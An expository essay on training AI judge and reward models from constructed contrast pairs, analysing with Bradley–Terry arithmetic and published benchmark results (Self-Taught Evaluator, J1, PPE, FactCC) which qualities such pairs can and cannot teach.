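# What Constructed Contrast Pairs Cannot Teach an AI Judge

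## How contrast pairs train a judge, and four ways a quality can go missing

A *judge* is a language model that grades the output of other language models. Given a request and one or more answers, it returns a score or a verdict on which answer is better. In *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) say judges became popular because older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which works badly for open-ended requests. Developers now use judges to compare models, filter content, pick out relevant documents for a search system, and choose a software agent's next step.

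Developers also use judges to train other models. A *reward model* gives each answer a numerical score, and training makes a second model more likely to produce answers with high scores. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, lists what this single score has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, plus the psychology and culture of whoever compared the answers. Training optimizes strongly for the score, so if the score does not respond to some quality, the second model can lose that quality without scoring any lower.

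The usual way to teach a judge what "better" means is to pay people to compare answers. Lambert says a typical contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, and that the two sides throw out much of the first batches while they narrow down what they want. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) write in *Self-Taught Evaluators* that mathematics and code require expert annotators, and that the labels become outdated because they compare answers from older, weaker models.

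A *contrast pair* is two answers to one request, built so that one (the *chosen* answer) is better than the other (the *rejected* answer). These pairs attract interest because the method of construction determines the label, so they need no annotator and can be made in any quantity. They can clearly teach a judge something about correctness. Whether they can teach it anything about tone, or about when a warning is appropriate, depends on how the two answers come to differ.

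### Making the worse answer

The most direct method is to take a good answer and damage it. A builder can change a date, delete a step from a proof, or have a strong model write an answer with a mistake in it. Li and colleagues mention erroneous answers written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, among the sources of training data for judges. A cruder version skips the good answer and prompts a model for a bad one. Wang and colleagues trained a working judge this way, though it was weaker than the one their main method produced. Damaging a good answer gives the builder more control, because whoever planted the error knows what it is and usually where it is.

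Wang and colleagues' main method changes the request instead of the answer. A model first answers the user's request normally, and this becomes the chosen answer. The model then writes a modified request, "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and answers it as well as it can. This second answer becomes the rejected one, because it is fluent and competent but doesn't fit the original request. For example, if the user asked for a three-day itinerary in Rome, the rejected answer might be a good three-day itinerary in Florence. The word *corruption* covers both this method and damaging an answer directly.

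When a request has a checkable result, the builder does not need to corrupt anything. Wang and colleagues also built pairs from GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems with known solutions. They sampled many answers from one model, then paired an answer whose final result was right, as the chosen one, with an answer whose final result was wrong, as the rejected one. Lambert describes a similar method for instructions that a program can check. For example, a model is asked to describe the ocean in lowercase and asked again without the lowercase rule, and the answer that follows the rule is preferred. An advantage of the GSM8K pairs is that their wrong answers are mistakes a model really made. Neither method works for requests whose results can't be checked this way, such as a letter of condolence.

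*Weak-model sampling* needs no checker. ALMoST, the method in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), collects answers to the same request from models of different sizes, under prompts of different quality, and assumes that the larger, better-prompted model wrote the better answer. A reward model then trains on these presumed rankings. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. Its chosen answers come from a 3-billion-parameter model and its rejected answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family. The team used these pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter answering model directly, without a judge, and it matched Tülu 3, an open model whose builders had used far stronger models to write and score the training answers. The smaller model will sometimes write the better answer, so the assumption holds only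 on average. The builder also can't control how the rejected answer is worse, because that depends on the weaknesses of small models.

### What one pair changes

Most reward models rest on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 to turn comparisons into scores. Describe each answer by a list of features, that is, numbers for how correct it is, how warm it is, and so on. The judge holds one weight per feature, and an answer's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Write *w* for the list of weights and *d* for the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. Then

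P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(w·d)

Here w·d is the gap between the two scores, found by multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

Training adjusts the weights so that the labels become more probable. The standard loss is −log sigmoid(w·d), and one step downhill on it changes the weights to

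w + rate × (1 − sigmoid(w·d)) × d

The middle factor measures how far the judge was from certainty in the right verdict. It is near 0 when the judge already strongly favoured the chosen answer and near 1 when it strongly favoured the rejected one. The same factor multiplies every entry of d, so a feature on which d is zero gets no update, whatever the rate and however badly the judge misjudged the pair.

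Suppose a toy judge has four features and a learning rate of 1. In pair A, the rejected answer is wrong and off topic but exactly as warm and as hedged as the chosen one. In pair B, the rejected answer is wrong and happens to be a little warmer than the chosen one. Training on each pair starts from the same weights.

| | Correctness | Staying on topic | Warmth | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
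| Pair A: d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights after pair A | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Pair B: d | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Weights after pair B | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.2 |

For pair A the gap is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the sigmoid is 0.73, so each of the first two weights rises by the remaining 0.27. Any number of pairs like A would leave warmth at 0.3 and hedging at −0.2. For pair B the gap is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, the sigmoid is 0.59, and the factor is 0.41. The correctness weight rises by 0.41, and the warmth weight falls by half that, from 0.3 to 0.09. A second pair like B would take the warmth weight to about −0.05, and the judge would then mark answers down for being warm, although nobody had decided that warmth was bad.

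By the same arithmetic, the judge soon learns little from repeated easy pairs. A second pair like A adds only 0.18 to each weight, because the judge has become more confident. The judge also can't separate features that always vary together. Pair A gave equal credit to correctness and staying on topic, and more copies of it would not show which mattered more. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a medical example in which the chosen answer is cautious and cites its uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and leaves out a critical caveat. The label doesn't show how much of the preference is due to the caution, or how much the rater would have valued brevity in some other pair. Zhao also proves that adding any constant to the scores of all answers to one request leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Whatever two answers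 share cancels out, so the scores don't show whether either answer is good in absolute terms.

Geng and colleagues came close to isolating a single feature in a real model. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, whose answers averaged 5.9 bold section headings. They then trained it with direct preference optimization, which applies a loss of the Bradley–Terry form to the answering model itself. When both answers in each training pair had three headings, the average after training was 6.1, almost unchanged. The experiment tested formatting in an answering model, so it is indirect evidence about warmth in a judge, but the result matches the equation's prediction.

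### Where a quality drops out

The simplest way for a quality to go missing is *no variation*, where the two answers in a pair never differ in it. If every customer-service reply in a dataset, right or wrong, opens with the same courteous sentence, a judge can learn which replies get the refund policy right but nothing about courtesy. Courtesy is then not a *measurable preference*, the term Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use in *What's In My Human Feedback?* for a feature that varies between the two answers and so could in principle shape what a model learns. In their example, a dataset cannot measure a preference between secular and traditional values if both answers in every pair are secular or both are traditional.

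Movva and colleagues studied comparisons that people had labelled, so the problem lies in the answers, and human labels would not fix it. An annotator who cares a lot about courtesy cannot show it when choosing between two equally courteous replies. Movva and colleagues also found that the sampling method determines how the answers differ. Answers drawn at random from ordinary models tend to differ in style, tone and refusal, while answers from a model instructed to be diverse differ more in content, such as luxury versus budget recommendations. Pairs made by corrupting an answer probably differ in fewer ways than either, because a careful builder tries to change only one thing.

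Some qualities are missing because the better version never appears in the pairs. The chosen side of a contrast pair is usually the *ordinary answer*, meaning what the generating model writes by default, and the rejected side is something worse. Such pairs have a *ceiling at the ordinary answer*, because they include worse answers but never better ones. Suppose a user writes, "My father is moving in next month with his walking frame. What size rug suits a room four metres by five?" An ordinary answer gives a sensible size, and a more helpful one also mentions that a loose rug can trip someone with a walking frame.

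The usual ways of constructing a pair don't teach this difference. Damaging the ordinary answer can produce a wrong size or mix up feet and metres. Altering the request can produce a good answer about curtains instead. A smaller model will most likely give a worse size and also leave out the warning about tripping. The warning is missing from the chosen answer and from every rejected one, because damage can only remove what is there and the ordinary answer never included the warning. To teach the difference, a pair needs the ordinary answer on the *rejected* side, and a person or a better model has to write the answer that beats it.

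The results on headings limit this argument. When Geng and colleagues trained a model on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, its average number of headings rose from 5.9 to 81.1, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. Training it only to imitate the three-heading answers had lowered the average to 4.4. A pair therefore teaches a direction, and when pairs vary a quality, a judge can learn to prefer answers that go further in that direction than the chosen one.

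Subtle helpfulness might fall on either side of that line. If a judge represents noticing the tripping hazard as more of the attention to the user's situation that damaged answers lack, it could extrapolate to that case. If it represents noticing an unstated need as a separate feature, the difference on that feature is zero in every pair and the ceiling holds. As the 81 headings show, extrapolation can also favor more of a feature when more is no longer an improvement.

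Third, some qualities have *no fixed better side*. Answers do vary in these qualities, but which answer is better depends on the request or the person, so the construction cannot supply the label. Somebody who has just failed a driving test may welcome a joke from one friend and resent the same joke from another. Movva and colleagues found that informality and jokes tended to win in comparisons drawn from Reddit, while annotators in two other datasets marked them down. A builder who always puts the joking answer on the rejected side teaches the judge a rule against jokes. If the builder alternates sides, the updates push the same weight up and then down, and roughly cancel. Construction works when the request settles which answer is better, as with "make it funny" or the lowercase rule above, but fails when that depends on something only the user knows.

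In *trace of construction*, shown by pair B in the table, the judge learns the marks left by how the worse answer was made. Students use a similar shortcut when they pick the longest option on a multiple-choice exam because examiners take more care in wording the true one. In weak-model sampling, if the smaller model in each pair tends to write shorter answers, a judge could get most of the labels right by counting words. It would then mark down a good answer for being brief.

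This problem trades off against the problem of no variation. The more cleanly a builder isolates the planted flaw, the less the answers differ in other qualities, and the less the judge can learn about those qualities. If the builder lets other qualities vary without controlling them, the judge learns to prefer whichever direction happens to be more common in the better answers. Builders can balance the pairs for features such as length, but only for features somebody has thought to measure.

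### Limits of the argument

The toy judge makes the argument look more conclusive than it is, partly because real judges aren't trained from scratch. Training on contrast pairs starts from a *seed model*, a language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, usually followed by instruction training that shaped how it handles tone, caution and contested values. In the table, the warmth weight is 0.3 both before and after pair A, so that judge still prefers warm answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method assumes a capable seed model already reasonably aligned with human preferences. If a judge handles tone well after training on contrast pairs, that ability may come entirely from its seed model.

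A real judge's features also overlap, so training on one quality can shift another. Suppose the judge has a single feature, such as "reads as the work of a careful writer", which rises by 1 when an answer is correct and by 0.4 when it is warm. Give it a starting weight of 0.5. Training on a pair that differs only in correctness raises this weight to about 0.88. The credit a warm answer earns through the feature then rises from 0.2 to 0.35, although warmth never varied in the pair. Real judges do show some kind of spillover. After Wang and colleagues trained one only on right and wrong mathematics answers, it also did better on a benchmark's safety questions. Spillover can just as easily make a judge worse, and nothing in the pairs controls its direction.

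Many judges have no explicit scores to update and instead write out their reasoning, then a verdict. Wang and colleagues train such a judge by sampling several pieces of reasoning per pair, discarding those whose verdict disagrees with the constructed label, and training the judge to reproduce one of the rest. The Bradley–Terry equation does not describe this training directly, but a weaker version of its lesson still applies. If two answers have the same tone, the label can't be used to separate good remarks about tone from poor ones, because either kind can come before a correct verdict. The judge still learns to imitate the remarks about tone in the reasoning that was kept, so training may reinforce the seed model's habits in judging tone without adding new information about it.

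The claim to test is that contrast pairs add nothing to a judge's ability to assess a given quality. This is narrower than saying the judge is blind to that quality, because it may still be quite good at assessing it. The test is to run the trained judge and its seed model on answers that people have ranked for that quality. A blind judge would score about 50 per cent on two-way choices. If the claim is right, the trained judge should score about the same as its seed, whether that is 50 per cent or 80. A clear fall below the seed suggests that the judge picked up a trace of the pairs' construction or that training had harmful spillover. A clear rise means that something from the pairs carried over, so the claim fails for that quality.

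## Self-Taught Evaluator and J1: correctness scores against human preference scores

Meta researchers have come close to running this test three times. Each time they trained a Llama model as a judge on contrast pairs alone and published its scores beside the original model's. Some scores cover answers that are plainly right or wrong, and others cover answers that people had compared. Wang and colleagues released Self-Taught Evaluator in August 2024, and two successors that reuse most of its pairs, EvalPlanner and J1, followed in 2025.

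At 70 billion parameters, Self-Taught Evaluator and J1 both became several points better at picking correct answers but no better at predicting which answer people would vote for. This is roughly what the claim predicts, but human votes are noisy, a model with no judge training shows nearly the same pattern, and the 8-billion-parameter J1 doesn't show it at all.

### Training Self-Taught Evaluator

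Wang and colleagues took their requests from WildChat, a public log of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They used Mixtral, an open model, to sort the requests into categories including coding, creative writing, advice and role-play, and kept only the 20,582 reasoning requests because they expected these to be challenging. The selected requests lean toward logic and science, while WildChat has a larger share of requests about relationships and entertainment. This filter therefore removed many of the requests where tone or taste matters most before the researchers built any pairs.

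Mixtral then wrote both answers in every pair, one to the user's request and one to an altered version of it. The paper prints one training example, in which the two answers barely differ. The user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000", and both answers use the same formula to get 35 per cent. The chosen answer calls this the percentage difference, while the rejected one calls it the percentage increase, which is arguably more exact because 35 per cent is the rise from 12,000. The judgment printed with the pair identifies no error in either answer and gives them the same marks on four of five criteria, but favours the chosen answer for using a more specific term. Training reinforces that reason because the verdict matches the label. One example can't show how common such pairs are, and Wang and colleagues give no count.

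For each pair, the team sampled 15 judgments and kept one at random from those whose verdict matched the constructed label. They shuffled the order of the answers and balanced the data so that "A is better" and "B is better" came up equally often. Then they trained the seed model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to reproduce the kept judgments. They ran five rounds, starting from the seed model each time. Mixtral wrote the judgments for the first round, and the judge from the previous round wrote them for each later round.

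The team dropped a pair if all 15 judgments of it were wrong, so those pairs had no effect on the weights. In the Bradley–Terry update, by contrast, the pairs a judge gets most badly wrong change the weights most. Dropping these pairs means a judge can become more consistent at distinctions it already draws some of the time, but gets no correction where it is reliably mistaken.

### Gains that depend on the benchmark

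Wang and colleagues tested the judge on three benchmarks that define "better" differently. *RewardBench* (2024), the first standard benchmark for reward models, has 2,985 requests in the categories Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Many of its pairs come from existing benchmarks, with labels checked by hand, and some set a correct program against a buggy one. MT-Bench measures how often the judge agrees with people who compared two answers, excluding pairs they called a tie. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, people rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the answer with the higher total counts as better.

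| Benchmark | Seed | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 75.4 | 88.3 | +12.9 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 58.9 | 84.2 | +25.3 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 | +2.5 |
| MT-Bench, agreement with people | 77.8 | 78.9 | +1.1 |
| HelpSteer2, agreement with people's ratings | 65.5 | 71.0 | +5.5 |

The gain on MT-Bench is too small to mean much. Agreement varied between 77.5 and 79.0 across rounds, and GPT-4 scored 79.1 on the same test.

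Between the seed and the fifth round, agreement rose from 73.8 to 81.8 on coding questions and from 80.0 to 82.5 on mathematics, while it fell from 70.0 to 68.5 on writing and from 78.8 to 75.2 on role-play. One would expect this split from pairs that teach correctness, but it is less clear in the earlier rounds. The mathematics score was 73.3 in round four, and the writing score was above the seed's in three of the five rounds. Scores on coding, reasoning, science and the humanities were above the seed's in every round, and scores on extracting information from a text were always below the seed's. On writing and role-play the judge ended up roughly where its seed was, with no reliable gain or loss.

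HelpSteer2 is harder to reconcile with the claim, because people supplied its ratings and the judge's agreement with them rose by 5.5 points. However, correctness is one of the five ratings, and wrong answers are seldom helpful. When Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2 as training data, they followed a recommended formula that gives correctness the largest weight. A judge that improved only at spotting errors would therefore also agree more with these ratings. The published scores don't separate the ratings, so we can't tell whether the judge improved at anything else.

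The large gain on Chat Hard may overstate the judge's improvement. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, complain that test builders often make the rejected answer by damaging the chosen one or by "modifying the prompt to produce forced errors". Wang and colleagues built their training pairs by modifying the prompt, so to the extent that RewardBench contains pairs made the same way, the judge had trained on the kind of flaw it was tested on. Frick and colleagues also found that, among strong reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with lower human ratings for the models trained on their verdicts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared 31 leading open reward models and found no consistent improvement on seven newer benchmarks as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90.

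### Which pairs, and whose labels

The choice of requests mattered at least as much as the method of making the worse answer. Wang and colleagues trained the same seed for one round on pairs from each of four sources. Altered-request pairs built on WildChat's reasoning questions raised the Chat Hard score from 58.9 to 70.6, but the same recipe applied to WildChat's coding questions lowered it to 55.9. Right and wrong answers to GSM8K mathematics problems left it almost unchanged at 58.8, and pairs that people had labelled for harmlessness lowered it to 55.4. All four sources raised the overall score by about four points or more, mostly through the Safety category. An altered coding request probably yields a working program for a similar task, and learning to reject that program does little to help a judge of conversation.

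The team also trained judges on about 10,000 human labels from HelpSteer2, using the same seed and the same way of sampling judgments. After one round, the judge trained on human labels led on RewardBench, 85.6 to 83.9. After four rounds, the judge trained on constructed pairs had overtaken it, 87.7 to 87.0, and a fifth round raised the constructed-pair judge to 88.3.

This result is narrower than it sounds, though. Nvidia trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 that scores responses directly, without writing out its reasoning, and it reached 88.8 starting from a Llama 3 model of the same size. The judge trained on human labels also did better on RewardBench's Reasoning category in every round, while the judge trained on constructed pairs did better on Chat Hard. That is the reverse of what we would expect if constructed pairs simply taught correctness and human labels taught preference. Wang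 and colleagues also made this comparison only on RewardBench. Agreement with people's votes on MT-Bench would have been a more informative test of whether human labels teach anything that constructed pairs don't.

### EvalPlanner and J1

Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, reused 17,588 of the WildChat pairs and added 4,141 pairs of right and wrong solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Their judge, EvalPlanner, writes a plan for grading answers to the request without seeing either answer, then applies the plan to both and gives a verdict.

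For each request, the team sampled five plans and carried out each plan eight times, four times with the answers in each order. Judgments that matched the constructed label became chosen examples, and those that didn't became rejected ones. The team then trained the judge on pairs of chosen and rejected judgments with direct preference optimization.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on the same data with reinforcement learning. The model writes five judgments of each pair. A judgment earns 1 if its verdict matches the constructed label and 0 otherwise, and training makes the judgments that score above the group's average more likely. The team put both orders of every pair into the same training batch because judges often favour whichever answer comes first or last.

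Whitehouse and colleagues then ran EvalPlanner, J1 and their seeds on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark from Frick and colleagues. PPE is the best available test here because it has separate scores for human preference and correctness.

The preference half comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Frick and colleagues took 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 strong models. A judge's score is the share of votes it matches, excluding ties. For the correctness half, they took questions with checkable answers in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. They had one model answer each question 32 times, then paired answers that passed the check with answers that failed it. Because the same model wrote both answers, style reveals little about which one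 is correct. A baseline that judged by length alone scored 46 per cent, slightly below chance.

The table also includes two Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the long reasoning of its model R1. Neither was trained as a judge.

| Judge | Judge training | Human preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (seed) | none | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | none | 59.4 | 58.4 |
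| EvalPlanner 8B | 22,000 pairs | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| J1 8B | 22,000 pairs | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (seed) | none | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | none | 66.1 | 71.1 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 22,000 pairs | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| J1 70B | 22,000 pairs | 66.3 | 72.9 |

At 70 billion parameters, J1 gained 7.2 points on correctness and 0.4 on preference. EvalPlanner gained 4.5 on correctness and lost 0.3 on preference. Whitehouse and colleagues used about 10,200 preference pairs, so sampling error alone is about half a point on each preference score, and neither preference change differs clearly from zero. J1's largest correctness gain was on mathematics, from 73.1 to 86.0, which is unsurprising because some of its training pairs came from MATH and the test pairs were built the same way. But it also gained 4.7 to 6.9 points on each of the other four subjects.

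On RewardBench's Chat Hard subset, J1 scored 90.1, up from the seed model's 77.4 and ahead of DeepSeek-R1's 83.6. Whitehouse and colleagues take this as a sign that J1 is better than R1 at judging requests without a checkable answer. But on the human votes in PPE, R1 leads J1 by 68.0 to 66.3. Both tests concern open-ended conversation, though only PPE's labels come from users choosing between answers to their own requests.

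J1 also comes in a version that sees one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. In a single pass, the 70-billion-parameter version got 65.0 on correctness and 50.6 on preference, which is no better than guessing. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the results to 74.8 and 65.1. This probably helped because two competent answers often received the same score in a single pass, and a tie does not count as a match. The averaged correctness result was the best of any J1 judge, but the preference result was still slightly below what the untrained seed achieves by comparing the answers directly.

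### Why the small judge gained on both

The 8-billion-parameter J1 is an exception to the pattern. It scores 3.9 points higher than its seed on human preference and 4.5 points higher on correctness. By this comparison, something in its training did carry over to human preference.

The seed, Llama 3.1 8B, is a weak judge, which probably explains much of this. On the correctness pairs, swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict 44 per cent of the time, and J1's training reduced that to 37 per cent. People's votes depend partly on whether an answer is right and on topic. A judge that can barely detect either will match more votes as it gets better at detecting them, even if it learns nothing about tone or taste. The 70-billion-parameter seed could already detect both, so the votes it still gets wrong may depend on other things. J1 8B scores 60.3, still well below the 65.9 that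 the larger seed reaches with no judge training.

This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and the EvalPlanner scores complicate it. EvalPlanner 8B trained on the same pairs and scored lower than its seed model on both halves, so whether anything carries over at this size depends heavily on the training method.

### How much noise is in the votes

Another possible explanation for the flat preference scores at 70 billion parameters is that they had little room to rise. People disagree, and a judge can't predict a vote that could have gone either way. Strong judges score close together on PPE's preference half. GPT-4o scored 67.1, DeepSeek-R1 68.0, and a DeepSeek reward model trained on 237,000 preference pairs 68.3. Frick and colleagues reached 68.6 by combining several strong judges. If the limit is near 68, J1's seed was already close to it before training.

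PPE alone can't show where the limit is, because each record is one user's vote on a conversation that nobody else judged. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used two datasets with several annotators per pair, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, to examine how reward models behave on pairs where annotators agree and on pairs where they disagree.

*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) estimates this limit for speech. It defines the human ceiling as the share of individual listeners who side with the majority, on pairs with a clear majority. The ceiling was 0.887 for recordings full of audible defects and 0.764 for commercial speech systems. When the researchers randomly split the fifteen listeners for each commercial pair into halves, the two halves preferred the same clip only 53 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent for the defective recordings. Listeners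 agreed less when the systems were better. PPE's votes compare 20 strong chat models, so a ceiling between 70 and 80 per cent would not be surprising, although speech clips are only a loose guide to chat answers.

Reward models trained by Liu and colleagues provide direct evidence that the ceiling is above 68. They were trained on 26 million preference pairs. People verified a small part of these, and language models labelled much of the rest, guided by the human labels. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.6 on PPE's preference half and 75.1 on correctness. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 65.3 on preference, about level with J1's 70-billion-parameter seed. The votes evidently contain a learnable signal that the large Llama model had not learned. These scores call for some caution, because the training pairs came from more than 40 public collections, and Frick and colleagues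 acknowledge that PPE's votes could leak into training data.

A little arithmetic shows how far noise can go as an explanation. Suppose that in every pair a share *m* of people prefer the more popular answer, and that a judge picks the popular answer with probability *a*. The judge then matches a random person's vote with probability

a·m + (1 − a)(1 − m) = (1 − m) + a(2m − 1)

A perfect judge has a = 1 and scores m, so m is the highest possible score. Each one-point increase in how often the judge picks the popular answer raises its benchmark score by only 2m − 1 points. If m is 0.75, the score rises by half of the real improvement.

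Since one model has reached 70.6, m must be at least 0.706 and the factor at least 0.41. If J1 had improved as much at picking popular answers as it did at picking correct ones (7.2 points), its preference score would have risen by about 3 points or more, but it rose by 0.4. Real votes are not all split in the same proportion, and if the seed already got the lopsided pairs right, the close ones would leave less to gain than this estimate. Noise therefore accounts for some of the gap between the two halves of PPE, but probably not all of it.

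### Reasoning practice without judge training

The R1-distilled Llama models pose a more serious problem for the claim. DeepSeek made them by training Llama models on 800,000 examples of R1's long reasoning, without teaching them to judge. Yet at 70 billion parameters, the distilled model beat the seed by 5.4 points on correctness and 0.2 on preference, very close to the pattern for J1 and EvalPlanner. At 8 billion parameters, it gained 3.7 and 3.0 points, again much like J1. So training on contrast pairs isn't needed to produce the pattern, and the pattern alone can't show what contrast pairs lack.

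Much of what J1 gets from its pairs is probably practice in working through problems. Whitehouse and colleagues found that J1, in its reasoning, lists criteria, writes its own reference answer and rechecks both answers for errors. Writing a reference answer works very well for judging answers to a mathematics problem, but it helps much less with a request for advice, where a good answer needn't resemble the reference.

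Experiments with EvalPlanner suggest the same. Saha and colleagues trained a version from Llama 3.1 70B on only 2,500 MATH pairs and tested it on RewardBench. Teaching the model to give only a verdict raised the overall score from 84.0 to 86.2. Teaching it to reproduce plans and reasoning that led to correct verdicts gave 86.8, and adding preference optimization between good and bad reasoning gave 90.5. This last version's Chat Hard score rose from 70.2 to 79.8, even though all its training pairs were mathematics. Mathematics pairs had not improved Chat Hard in Self-Taught Evaluator, which started from a weaker seed model and learned only by imitating correct judgments. The difference suggests that how a judge is trained to reason can matter more than the subject of the pairs.

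Better reasoning accounts for the rise in correctness, but it doesn't explain why the preference score stayed flat when Liu and colleagues could raise it. The content of the training pairs is a likely explanation. Human preferences guided many of the labels that Liu and colleagues used, while J1's labels record only which answer was correct or which one answered the original request. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model beats the 70-billion-parameter J1 by 4.3 points on preference and by 2.2 on correctness. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differ in training method and in the amount of data, with 26 million pairs for Liu and colleagues' model and 22,000 for J1.

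*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which applies the recipe to questions about images, notes that a dataset's known answer shows which response is correct, but that this is not the same as showing which one people would prefer.

The cleanest test would train the same seed model with the same method, once on constructed pairs and once on human votes, and report PPE correctness and human preference scores for each. None of the judges here provides this comparison. They also all start from Llama models released in 2024, and comparable scores for a 2026 judge trained only on constructed pairs are scarce, if they exist at all.

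Whether a flat preference score matters depends on the judge's job. Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model, put them on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. A reward model's agreement with human votes predicted its copy's popularity better than its accuracy at spotting correct answers did. So a judge like J1 might be good for picking the right solution out of 32 attempts but little better than its seed for training a chat model people like. But when the researchers adjusted the popularity ratings for style, the human-vote scores predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness scores predicted them just as well as before. Human votes partly reflect a taste for certain kinds of formatting and length, which J1 didn't learn from its pairs.

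## Planted errors and the errors models really make

J1's gains on PPE's correctness pairs are encouraging because the wrong answers there are mistakes models made on their own, and a judge is useful only if it catches such mistakes. But none of J1's training pairs were made by damaging a good answer, the most direct way to make a rejected one, so we can learn little about that method from its results.

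Answers with planted errors are good training material only if those errors resemble the ones capable models make on their own. Researchers in automatic summarization ran into this problem in 2019, before language-model judges were common. A model trained on their planted errors learned something useful about real ones, but the planted errors did not cover many of the kinds that real systems make.

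### Rule-made errors in news summaries

A summarization system can write a fluent sentence that the article doesn't support. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) cites studies that found such errors in up to 30 per cent of summaries. The team wanted a model that would flag these errors, but crowdworkers agreed too little for their labels to be usable, so the team used rules to generate its own labelled examples.

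"Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization" built its training examples from single sentences in CNN and Daily Mail news articles. A sentence counted as correct if it was left alone or paraphrased by translating it into another language and back. To make an incorrect one, a program swapped a name, a number or a pronoun, or added or removed a "not". Replacement names and numbers came from the same article. The researchers chose these edits after finding that summarizers' errors mostly involved names, numbers and pronouns. They also duplicated or deleted random words in the training examples so that the model would tolerate garbled text. This gave 1,003,355 examples, about half of them incorrect.

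The model they trained, FactCC, started from BERT, a small language model from 2018. It classifies a sentence as consistent or inconsistent with an article. Unlike the judges discussed so far, it doesn't compare two answers, but its training relies on the same corruption.

The team tested FactCC on 503 sentences that were written by real summarization systems and that the team had labelled itself. It scored 74.2 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. The same starting model, BERT, scored 51.5 when trained on a large dataset for logical inference and 52.1 when trained on one for fact-checking. Training on planted errors therefore helped BERT detect real ones, while training on labelled data for related tasks barely helped.

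Kryściński and colleagues found that most of the cases FactCC got wrong were commonsense mistakes by the summarizer, which they describe as "easy to spot for humans, but hard to define as a set of transformations". A program can swap two names without understanding the article, but it needs some understanding to imitate a summarizer's mistakes.

Their printed examples also suggest how the edits could reveal which sentences were altered. One edit turns "Charlton coach Guy Luzon had said" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said". Another turns "his estranged wife" into "your estranged wife" in a news report. A reader can reject both without seeing the article. A model trained on many such sentences can get labels right by spotting incoherent sentences, which won't help it with a false sentence that reads smoothly. A few examples can't show how common such edits were. The direct check would be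 to hide the article and see how many labels the model still gets right.

### Errors that summarizers make unprompted

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compares planted errors with real ones. Some of the planted errors came from the FactCC recipe. For the others, Goyal and Durrett took a paraphrasing model's tenth-best paraphrase of a good summary, assuming that low-ranked paraphrases contain more factual errors. This second method resembles weak-model sampling, because the errors come from a model rather than a rule.

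To study real errors, they annotated 100 summaries that BART, a strong summarizer at the time, wrote for XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and the summaries that ten systems wrote for 50 CNN and Daily Mail articles. They sorted the errors by what was wrong (a name or number, an event, another noun phrase, or something else) and by whether the summary misrepresented information from the article or added information that wasn't there.

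On XSum, 60 per cent of BART's errors were inventions. The FactCC edits can't easily produce an invention, because the replacement names and numbers come from the article. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, only 14 per cent of summaries contained an error, and most of those errors muddled an event while combining several sentences into one. In one case, two boys in hospital after a trip to the US Virgin Islands became boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands". The planted data contained muddled events too, but almost all of them were pronoun swaps.

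Goyal and Durrett report that models trained on either kind of planted error did poorly on real ones. Training on human labels worked better, especially when the labels marked which words were wrong. This doesn't contradict FactCC's 74 per cent, because Kryściński and colleagues compared FactCC with models trained for other tasks, while Goyal and Durrett compared planted errors with human labels for the same task.

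Models trained on human-labelled XSum errors did not transfer to the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Real errors from one setting can therefore be as unhelpful in another as planted ones. This suggests that the main problem is a mismatch between the errors in training and the errors in use, which is very likely when the training errors are artificial.

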